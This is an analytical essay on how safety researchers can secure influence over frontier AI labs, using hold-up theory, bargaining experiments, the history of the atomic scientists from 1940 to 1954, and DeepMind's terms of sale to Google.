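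For safety work, the most doubtful assumption is that both sides know what the method is worth. If a researcher thinks the method has prevented a disaster and a manager thinks it has only slowed a launch, no sequence of announcements and fines will reveal a value they agree on. The objection is stronger for ordinary commercial terms, and it is a reason not to assume that a promise was impossible to write down just because nobody tried.

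### Boards as neutral holders of control

If neither the lab's managers nor its safety staff can safely hold the residual control rights, the two groups could give those rights to a third party. Blair and Stout argue that the board of a public company already has this role. Executives, employees, investors and sometimes lenders all make investments that are hard to recover, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the result. They each have a reason to slack if their shares are fixed in advance, and they waste effort fighting over the proceeds if the division is left until afterwards.

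In Blair and Stout's solution, everyone gives up control to the corporation itself, headed by a board that none of them commands. They call this a "mediating hierarchy" and consider it a second-best solution. *The team production theory* summarises the intended benefit: the company can credibly promise not to exploit people who invest in it, and so obtains their investment more cheaply. The board may not have to act often. According to *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs*, people inside a company have a reason to settle their own disputes because most of them don't want a decision referred to the board.

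A safety researcher may accept managers' promise if she believes that directors with no stake in the launch would stop them from breaking it. This reasoning is much of the theory behind the unusual governance charters of some frontier labs.

*The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) points out that the theory is clearer about who decides than about the criterion they should use, which is where such a charter most needs help. A board that must balance everyone's interests can justify almost any decision. A charter can name a mission as the criterion, but a mission such as benefiting humanity leaves directors nearly as much discretion.

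Directors' independence may also be weaker than the theory requires. Blair and Stout wrote about public companies, and they note that private companies often adopt rules that keep shareholders in direct control. In an ordinary American company, shareholders, not employees, elect the directors. *Team Production Revisited* defends the model as a description of public companies even after two decades in which shareholders became more powerful. Alces (2014) argues almost the opposite, that boards of large public companies cannot do the job the law assigns them and that the real decision makers are the officers and the investors whom the firm can't do without. If Alces is right, a safety team that relied on the board would have relied on people who don't make the real decisions.

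### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* how a board with full legal power might decide very little. Formal authority is the right to decide, whereas real authority is effective control over what happens, and it depends on who has the information. In the model, a superior learns enough to judge a proposal with probability *E*, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends. The subordinate is informed with probability *e*, and so effectively makes (1 − *E*)*e* of the decisions.

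If a board can judge one proposal in ten for itself and its executives understand nine in ten, the executives effectively decide 81 per cent of the time, although the charter gives them no right to. If the board hires its own evaluators and can then judge half of the proposals, the executives' share falls to 45 per cent. In this theory, closer supervision also leads subordinates to put less effort into finding good proposals, because their recommendations count for less.

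Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that affect a subordinate's real authority, and both are common before a major launch. Directors who meet a few times a year and hear about a release two days beforehand will mostly have to trust the people who want it.

A safety team can also have real authority over a release without any right to stop it, if nobody else can interpret its test results. It loses that authority once managers can judge the results themselves or hire someone else who can. A written veto would protect the team against that loss, but not against managers who decide what the team gets to see.

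### Promises and threats in the laboratory

How much protection people need depends on how selfish their partners are. Ellingsen and Johannesson tested this in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* with 103 pairs of students at the Stockholm School of Economics. One student in each pair, the seller, could spend 60 Swedish kronor (between $7 and $8) to create 100. The other, the buyer, then proposed how to split the 100. If the seller rejected the split, neither student got any of the 100, and the seller still lost the 60 kronor. The pairs were anonymous and played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

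If everyone were selfish, the buyer would offer almost nothing, the seller would accept, and a seller who foresaw this would not invest. Nobody could communicate in one version of the game, while in the others either the seller or the buyer could send a written message.

| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer to those sellers | Their average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
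| Nobody | 40 | 35% | 48.6 | −12.9 |
| The seller | 33 | 64% | 63.3 | −6.4 |
| The buyer | 30 | 53% | 70.0 | +8.8 |

Investment was well above the predicted zero but far from complete. Sellers lost money on average unless the buyer could make promises. Without messages, five of the 14 buyers offered 20 kronor or less, and sellers rejected three of those offers. Four others offered 80, which splits the net gain equally.

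The most striking result is that people kept their promises more reliably than they carried out their threats. Ten sellers invested after their buyers explicitly promised them 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept their word. Nine sellers threatened to reject anything below a stated amount. Five of their buyers offered less, and only one of those five sellers carried out the threat. One of the other four had threatened to reject anything below 80 kronor but accepted 30.

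Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference with a model in which people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. If going back on a statement feels as bad as losing *l* kronor, the highest offer a buyer can credibly promise rises by *l* / (1 − 2*b*), where *b*, which must be below ½, measures how much he dislikes coming out ahead. The highest offer a seller can credibly threaten to reject rises by only *l* / (1 + 2*a*), where *a* measures how much she dislikes coming out behind. With *l* at 20, *b* at 0.25 and *a* at 1, the buyer's offer rises by 40 kronor and the seller's threshold by less than 7, though neither can exceed the fair offer of 80. A sense of fairness helps the buyer keep a fair promise, but a seller who rejects a poor offer makes the outcome even more unequal at her own expense.

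In a frontier lab, managers usually make the promises and safety staff make the threats. The experiment therefore gives researchers some reason to rely on a manager's word, and it suggests that managers may be right to doubt a threat to resign. However, the samples are small, and the rise in investment when buyers could send messages could be due to chance. Buyers also had to keep their promises within the same session, at a cost of a few dollars, whereas managers may have to keep theirs years later, when a delay could cost hundreds of millions.

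It also matters that the same person made the promise and had to keep it. In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested experimentally whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing someone's expectations. He concluded that expectations could not explain the results, and that people seem to value keeping a promise for its own sake. If so, a chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise to the safety team may feel much less bound by it.

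Other experiments give less reason to rely on trust without communication. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson let both sides make demands at the same time after the investment. Without messages, investment was low and the pairs coordinated badly. Erlei and Ross reviewed about ten experimental papers on hold-up and say most broadly confirm that people invest too little.

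### Contracts in the laboratory

Contracts can help even when theory predicts that they won't. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran an experiment with 960 participants in which one party's investment directly benefited the other. A training method that a safety team hands to a lab is this kind of investment. Standard theory predicts that a contract is useless here if the parties can renegotiate it. Yet option contracts, which give one side the right to trade on terms fixed beforehand, significantly raised investment compared with no contract.

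Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that people may have treated the contract as a reference point, a standard for what each side deserves. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested that idea on 328 students in Zurich in *Contracts as Reference Points*. Buyers chose between a rigid contract with one fixed price and a flexible one with a range of prices. Sellers competed for these contracts in an auction before anyone knew what production would cost. Under a flexible contract, the buyer later chose the price from the range. The seller could then do a poor job on purpose, which reduced the seller's payoff by 5 points and the buyer's by 40.

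When costs were low, sellers did a normal job in 94 per cent of the rigid contracts but only 75 per cent of the flexible ones, even though flexible contracts paid them more (an average of 51 points against 41). Selfish sellers would never have paid to do a poor job. Buyers paid more than the minimum in three-quarters of these flexible contracts. Overall, buyers earned about 78 points from a rigid contract and 69 from a flexible one, and they chose each half the time, whereas selfish buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract and paid the minimum.

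The pattern also held for individuals. Of the 68 sellers in the main version, 27 never did a poor job and 24 did a poor job only under flexible contracts. When Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, poor work became less common. When they assigned contracts at random instead of by auction, poor work became common under rigid contracts too. People apparently accept a low price if they competed for it, but resent one chosen from a range that included better prices.

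A lab that offers its safety team "up to 30 per cent" of its compute and delivers 10 may therefore cause more resentment than one that offers 8 and delivers 8. Resentment gives a team some leverage even after it has handed over its work, since people who feel cheated can maintain that work badly. Safety researchers may be less willing than students to use this leverage, because the damage could fall on the public as well as the lab. The Zurich experiment also had no investment stage, so it shows how people react to the terms of a deal but gives little evidence about whether they would sink years of work into one.

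### Evidence from workplaces

The best field evidence comes from a setting where the roles are reversed. Firms sank money into machinery and buildings, and their workers could then have exploited them by demanding higher wages. Card and colleagues studied 7,283 such firms in the Veneto region of Italy, and about 417,000 of their workers, between 1995 and 2001.

Card and colleagues test for hold-up by comparing how wages respond to a firm's earnings and to its capital. If workers and the firm share only what remains after the firm has covered its capital costs, an extra €1,000 of capital per worker should reduce the amount they share by the annual cost of that capital, roughly €100 to €120. If the workers hold up the firm, the reduction will be smaller. Simple comparisons between workers gave reductions from zero, which would mean complete hold-up, to about €130, depending on the measure of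 what workers could earn elsewhere. The researchers' preferred estimates, based on following the same workers in the same jobs, were around €100. Workers in more profitable firms earned more, but they don't seem to have taken the return on sunk capital. The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out some hold-up.

Veneto's firms kept investing, and Card and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that they won wage concessions by threatening to build their next plant in Eastern Europe. A safety team that keeps producing new methods can make a similar threat, but a team that has already delivered its one important idea cannot. The study shows that sunk investments and incomplete contracts don't always lead to exploitation. But it measures capital recorded in company accounts and rewards paid as wages, which don't include a researcher's credibility or her say over a release.

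The evidence on publishing rights comes from scientists choosing between jobs. Scott Stern (2004) compared offers that different employers had made to the same biologists, and found that jobs with more freedom to do and publish science tended to pay less. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates and found that some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any salary, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

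A lab could therefore avoid paying for publishing rights by hiring people who don't want them, but it would probably lose some talent. *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's paper based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, reports that more able researchers wanted more money to give up publishing. It also suggests that scientists who publish mainly to impress future employers may later demand higher pay or leave, which is what we would expect if publishing protects their outside option. Neither survey covered AI safety staff, and both relied on what people said they would accept. But the 2014 study did find that people who cared more about contributing to society put a higher price on publishing, and this presumably includes many safety researchers.

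Researchers who accept a lower salary in return for the right to publish could also face a hold-up. They give up pay every month for that right, but a lab can tighten its review of papers much more easily than it can cut their salaries.

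## Atomic scientists and their governments, 1940–1954

Between 1940 and 1945 the American government came to depend on a few hundred physicists and chemists, many of them refugees, and on research that Britain had started. The British and some of the scientists expected to influence how the United States would use or share what they had helped build. Officials recorded privately how much they still needed the other side, and many of those papers are now open.

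### Britain's share of the bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily. The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to study the idea. By July 1941 the committee had concluded that ten kilograms would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The project that followed was called Tube Alloys.

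Britain shared these findings without asking for anything definite in return. American work was drifting, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). Two scientific reviews, in May and July 1941, had found no prospect of a usable weapon soon. Several days after the second review, Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, received a draft of the MAUD report. He used the report's conclusions to brief President Roosevelt on 9 October.

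Two days later Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that they might coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill described the offer in a public statement of August 1945, reprinted in the Internet Archive's *Press Releases*, and said the two countries had joined their efforts as a result. He didn't mention that the British had been cool to the idea. He took until December to reply, and his advisers preferred to exchange information while keeping their own project separate. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, Robert Norris, a biographer of the American project's military head, General Leslie Groves, calls the British attitude in these years condescending.

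In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" (quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Tube Alloys*). He thought Britain still had something to bring to a merger but would soon have little or nothing. Britain's alternative, building its own plant, was also becoming less practical. The MAUD committee had estimated that a plant separating a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million, or about $20 million. By the end of 1942 the Americans expected theirs to cost $150 million, and Britain could not spare the labour or materials to build one during the war.

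In December 1942 Bush had to recommend a policy towards the British. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive), he assessed what the United States would lose if all exchange stopped. British results on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235, would be helpful but not vital. Losing a British-led reactor team in Canada would not fatally hamper the project. Canada might protest by withholding heavy water, which would slow the Americans but not cripple them. It might also withhold uranium ore, and Bush found that effect harder to judge.

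Britain had said it would not build a bomb during the war, so Bush saw no military reason to teach the British how. He recommended sharing only what they could use immediately, and nothing about bomb design. Roosevelt approved, and the British learned in January 1943 that the Americans had largely cut them off.

Britain's loss of leverage is easier to show than a broken American promise. Bush noted that he had worded his letters to Anderson about later relations so as "not to commit us in any way". He also thought the change fair, because both countries had the basic ideas and Americans had discovered that plutonium would probably explode. His colleague James Conant wanted to limit exchange to protect secrecy. Wellerstein points out that Conant was right to worry, because Klaus Fuchs, who came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team, was a Soviet spy. Wellerstein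 adds that Bush and Conant suspected the British of wanting prestige and commercial advantages after the war.

The State Department's *List of papers* shows that Churchill complained repeatedly to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins from February 1943. By the summer he had persuaded Roosevelt to reverse the policy. Britain had no more to offer the bomb project than it had in December, but Roosevelt needed Churchill's cooperation in the rest of the war, and this probably counted for more.

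Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, on 19 August. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. Arneson quotes the clauses on information in a later State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The two sides promised a "full and effective" exchange of scientific research, but only "ad hoc arrangements" for large plants, subject to the approval of a joint Combined Policy Committee.

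This was an incomplete contract, and Groves decided what it left open. Norris describes him using the wording about plants to withhold engineering knowledge. British scientists went to Los Alamos and made major contributions, but Groves kept them almost entirely out of the plutonium works at Hanford. The right of consent also gave Britain little influence. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, recounts that on 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative to the committee in Washington, told London that the Americans would soon need its views on using the bomb. Churchill and Anderson briefly discussed the proper form of consent, and Churchill initialled Britain's consent on 1 July.

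### What Britain could still withhold

Roosevelt and Churchill extended the bargain at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944. They agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. Only a handful of people knew about this agreement. Bush complained in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), another Atomic Archive document, that Roosevelt had settled postwar relations without consulting the Americans who had studied them. Congress did not learn about the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

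After the war, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British soon asked for help with plutonium reactors of their own. American negotiators replied that any new agreement would have to go on the United Nations' public register, which might upset talks on international control. They also did not want plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack. Truman recalled in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper extract in the Papers Past archive, that the joint committee reached complete deadlock on 15 April 1946.

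Britain's contribution was already sunk when Clement Attlee, now prime minister, argued that the country deserved help resuming the atomic work it had voluntarily given up during the war. Truman answered, in Arneson's summary, that he had understood the phrase to cover basic science and would not have signed a promise to help build plants. In August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited most exchange with any foreign country. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947) reports a frank remark by the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that people in London felt the Americans had not observed the wartime arrangements.

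Uranium was the one thing Britain still had that the Americans wanted. The two countries bought it jointly, and since July 1946 they had split new supplies equally. Ore was piling up in Britain, which had no reactors ready for it, while the American programme ran short. When Washington reopened talks in November 1947, four of its five aims concerned uranium. Under the deal of 7 January 1948, the Americans got most of the ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with Britain's right of consent. The British got information exchange in nine technical areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than the British wanted.

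| Date | What Washington still wanted from Britain | What Britain wanted from Washington | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | More research, though it already had the MAUD report | Not much, in the British view | Roosevelt offers joint work and Britain hesitates |
| December 1942 | Some help with diffusion and reactors | Results from plants Britain could not afford | The Americans restrict exchange |
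| August 1943 | Wartime goodwill and some scientists | Access to the whole project | Quebec Agreement |
| April 1946 | Continued cooperation over ore | Help with plutonium reactors | Deadlock, then the Atomic Energy Act |
| January 1948 | More of the ore, and an end to the consent clause | Any technical exchange | A narrow exchange |

The pattern resembles the obsolescing bargain, except that Britain's scientific contribution lost its bargaining value before the two governments had agreed on what Britain would receive in return. The ore gave Britain more leverage because Britain could go on withholding it. Even so, Britain got little for it, partly because the new law limited what American officials could offer, and partly because Britain badly needed American economic aid that winter.

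The legislators who passed the 1946 law did not know about the promise, which is the strongest evidence against calling the law a hold-up. A government may make a secret agreement sincerely, but the secrecy leaves those who must later honour it free to legislate as if it didn't exist. Britain recovered close cooperation only in 1958, after it had built and tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

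### Szilard's patents

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, bargained as an individual. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933 and applied for a British patent the next year. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) reports that he offered the patent to the Admiralty, the British navy's governing department, on condition that it stay secret. After moving to New York, he worked with Enrico Fermi to design a reactor, which could produce power or plutonium.

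Szilard made his boldest threat while the American government still had almost nothing. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* quotes the historian William Lanouette, who says that Szilard threatened to publish a paper on chain reactions unless promised research money arrived. Einstein passed on the hint. Lanouette credits the threat with producing the funds, but the dates make its effect uncertain. A government committee had recommended support in November 1939, and the first $6,000 arrived in February 1940. Einstein's letter mentioning the paper dates from 7 March, so the threat can at most have sped up or increased later funding.

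Patents looked like a more durable source of leverage, because a government that uses an invention someone else owns risks a claim for payment. Officials worried that scientists might use patents to control what became of their inventions, according to WVIA (2008), an American public broadcaster. Bush therefore had scientists on government contracts sign over all their rights. Szilard's earliest work on reactors was an exception, because he had done it before his government contract began in November 1940.

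The two sides settled in a contract dated 1 December 1943. Its cover sheet, which the United States Engineer Office (1944) sent to Szilard, gives a price of $15,417.60, about sixteen months of his salary at the time. His employment contract also required him to hand over any later inventions. Szilard seems to have gone a long time without pay as well. That December he wrote to the University of Chicago, which ran the laboratory where he worked, to ask for his back salary from 1 January.

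It is not completely clear whether Szilard wanted influence or just compensation. WVIA describes the quarrel as one about money, and the contract gave him only money. If he had hoped that ownership would give him a say over the bomb, he gave up that chance by selling in 1943. His position was already weak because a reactor based on his and Fermi's design had run in Chicago a year earlier, so the government had the working knowledge and faced only a possible lawsuit. Groves also distrusted Szilard and in October 1942 drafted a letter proposing to intern him as an enemy alien, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

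Szilard wrote again about his inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project after the war. But in the 1950s its general manager saw no reason to do more for him, pointing out that the negotiations had been long and that Szilard had had his own lawyer.

Inventors who owned something the government could not easily take did better. Glenn Seaborg's team in California had done most of the basic work on plutonium before it had a government contract, and Wellerstein reports in *Atomic Patents* that it took a decade to settle who owned the patents. French scientists had assigned their reactor patents to a French state agency in 1939. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) excerpts Groves's memoirs, in which he complained that these patents gave France far more bargaining power than they warranted. Szilard, by contrast, needed a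 job in Groves's project and had no government behind him.

### The Franck Report and the petition

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago scientists had finished most of what the project needed from them. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) explains that their main task had been to prove that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible, and that the main work had since moved to Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge. They had time to think about how the government might use the bomb. Germany, whose bomb they had feared, surrendered in May.

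Nobody had promised the Chicago staff a vote on using the bomb, though by some accounts James Franck, a Nobel prize-winning physicist, had joined on condition that he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level. The laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, wanted scientists to take part in the decision. On 2 June he briefed his staff about the Interim Committee, which was advising Truman on atomic policy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the briefing set off "a flurry of activity".

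Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard and Seaborg, finished *The Franck Report* on 11 June (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control much harder to achieve, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Compton and Franck took the report to Washington the next day, failed to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it at his office. There is no clear evidence that Stimson read it. If the accounts of Franck's condition are right, the government had formally kept its promise to him but given him very little.

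The decision to use the bomb was probably made before the Franck Report. On 1 June the Interim Committee had recommended bombing a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning. Byers infers from the report that Franck's group did not know this. Compton forwarded the report with a covering letter disagreeing with it. A panel of four scientists, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, then considered the question and on 16 June supported direct military use.

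In late May, Szilard had also taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, Truman's choice for secretary of state, who refused to pass it on, according to the Nuclear Museum. In July he circulated a petition to the president. The final version, dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test succeeded, had 70 signatures including his own. The signatories argued that the United States should not use atomic bombs on Japan unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities.

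Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was at the Potsdam conference, and Truman did not see it before the attacks of 6 and 9 August. Szilard later told the Atomic Energy Commission that the army had approved declassifying the petition in 1945 and then asked him to make it secret again. He could not, because he had already given away copies and kept no record of who had them.

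These events fit the prediction that a team has little influence after delivery, but the scientists never really tested their leverage. The petition contained no threat to stop work, and most of its signatories could not have delayed the bomb by stopping. People at Los Alamos might have been able to delay it, but most had not heard of the petition or the Franck Report. Peierls, who worked there, later wrote that they trusted Oppenheimer to represent them and overestimated the vision of those in charge. Groves's rule that staff discuss only their own part of the project made joint action across laboratories very difficult.

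Scientists also had real disagreements about using the bomb. The four on the panel had seen the same danger of an arms race but still recommended military use. In July, Farrington Daniels, the new director at Chicago, polled 150 of his staff. About 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use of the bomb, 15 per cent chose whatever was most effective militarily, and most of the rest wanted a harmless demonstration. The first option was ambiguous enough that both sides could cite it as support.

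The scientists had the most leverage in 1942 and 1943, when the army could not have built a bomb without them, but most of them feared a German bomb and would not have wanted to slow the work. Safety researchers who believe their lab must beat a more reckless rival would be in the same position. They may wait to make demands until the race seems won, and by then the lab may need them less.

### Influence after Hiroshima

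Atomic scientists mattered much more for several years after August 1945 than they had before, so their leverage did not simply decline once they had delivered the bomb. In October 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed military officers to run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed associations, went to Washington, testified and talked to the press. Truman dropped his support for the bill and backed a rival one from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's 1962 review of the official history, *The New World 1939-1946*, describes scientists becoming active participants in policy during this debate.

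The bombing had made the scientists' past work public and given them credibility that no official could take away. They could now explain atomic energy to voters and legislators who understood almost nothing about it, and they no longer depended on Groves to pass on their messages. For example, Groves's influence helped keep Szilard out of a job at the new Argonne National Laboratory, but Szilard still worked on the legislation.

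The scientists can't take all the credit for civilian control, since many members of Congress also disliked the idea of military control. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and the final act created the civilian commission the scientists wanted but also imposed strict secrecy rules that many of them opposed and cut Britain off from American atomic information.

Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gained the most influence. He was the leading scientist among the five consultants who wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the basis of the first American proposal to the United Nations. In January 1947 he became chairman of the General Advisory Committee, the group of scientists that Congress had created to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission. Delivering the bomb did not weaken his position, because the government now wanted his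 judgement about reactors, new weapons and Soviet progress.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, Lawrence and others urged the government to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The General Advisory Committee met on 28–30 October, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*. All eight members present opposed the crash programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, said the United States should never make such a weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it.

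Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee that the country should not go ahead. Truman decided against them on 31 January 1950. He broke no promise, because the act gave the committee only the right to advise.

Sunk contributions explain this defeat poorly, because nobody yet had a workable design for the hydrogen bomb and the government still needed physicists, much as it had for the atomic bomb in 1942. The opponents lacked leverage because other capable scientists wanted to do the work. A refusal by eight eminent advisers could therefore embarrass the government but not stop the project. Some of the doubters joined in once Truman had decided, including Fermi, who helped with the calculations that summer.

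The two sides also disagreed about strategy. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviet Union would build one whatever the Americans did. The General Advisory Committee thought a large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack, and it doubted that the existing hydrogen bomb design would work. Oppenheimer's opposition softened after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951, which he later called "technically so sweet" that one could not argue against trying it. This suggests that his technical objections had been sincere.

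Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but stayed on as a consultant with access to secrets. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been one of the two commissioners in favour of the hydrogen bomb. The charges dealt mostly with Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and one accused him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts. The commission voted four to one on 29 June to deny him clearance, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

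The commission's majority said it relied on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, not on his opinions. This is hard to accept completely, since he would have lost his official role the next day anyway. By revoking his clearance, Strauss and his colleagues also made it much harder for other agencies to consult him, because he could offer little advice on secret weapons without access to classified information, however good his judgement. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

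Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943 is the best evidence that his usefulness had protected him. Army security officers already knew about most of the associations that the board would later examine, and they did not want to clear him. Groves overruled them on 20 July because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". In 1954, when he was no longer essential, his career in government ended over much the same file.

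But the rules had also changed. The 1946 act required an investigation of character, associations and loyalty, and President Eisenhower had tightened the standard for government employees in 1953, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists. Groves testified at the hearing that he stood by his wartime decision to clear Oppenheimer, but that under his reading of the 1946 act he would not clear him now.

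## DeepMind's terms of sale to Google and its failed bid for autonomy

Unlike most of the atomic scientists, who handed over their work before asking for a say in its use, the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company, stated their conditions first. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, after Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, he did not have to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. The founders' leverage was probably highest during these negotiations, when Hassabis could still walk away and Google had received nothing.

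### What Google promised in 2014

Google agreed not to put DeepMind's technology to military use. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner, an alignment researcher who left the company in June 2026, has an obvious grievance, but when a TIME interviewer told Hassabis in April 2025 that he had signed such a contract, Hassabis defended the later change of policy and did not dispute that the contract had existed (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). The clause does not seem to be public.

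The founders also obtained an ethics board, but outsiders knew almost nothing about it. Within days of the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. Hassabis was still setting the board up later that year, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

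A person familiar with the deal told Hodson about a previously unknown contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company created it, and prevented Google from taking over that technology on its own. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

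There is little sign that the board did anything. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, describes a safety council meeting held at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that left Musk unimpressed. By most later accounts, that meeting, in 2015, was the council's only one. The council may not have been the board that Hodson's sources described, but neither is known to have blocked or changed anything Google wanted to do.

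Even a well-drafted contract offers little protection unless someone is willing to sue to enforce it. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and under British company law a majority of shareholders can remove a company's directors. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the agreement, Google could have replaced anyone who tried to enforce it on DeepMind's behalf. The founders would have been safer if they had also signed as individuals, but whether they did is not public. Employees who joined later almost certainly had no claim of their own.

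The agreement was also incomplete because it covered only AGI, which did not yet exist, and someone would have to decide when it did. Until then, Google could treat everything DeepMind made as ordinary company property.

### DeepMind Health

Google did little to test these terms for several years. Hodson reported in 2019 that the company had not interfered much with DeepMind's research. The exception was health care, where DeepMind had an app called Streams that warned hospital doctors when patients were getting worse. Suleyman, who led this work, had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. He had also set up an independent panel to review the health division.

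In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later DeepMind said its health team would join it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* described this as an apparent weakening of the promise on data. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, that Google could not use the data for other products, and that everyone had agreed the merger made sense. So Google may have kept the promise on data while ending the separation that had made people believe it.

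One member of the review panel, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. According to several people familiar with the event, he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, thought the panel's freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged. The panel could criticise the merger but had no power to stop it.

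### The talks about a separate legal structure

The founders spent years seeking stronger protection. DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Google called off the talks in late April 2021, and Parmy Olson reported their failure in the *Wall Street Journal* that May, a story retold in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

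Google had good reasons to refuse DeepMind autonomy. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies in the group only £54 million. A separate DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and compute, and Google would have been paying for technology that somebody else controlled. After seven years of funding, Google had a large sunk investment of its own and might reasonably have feared a hold-up by the founders.

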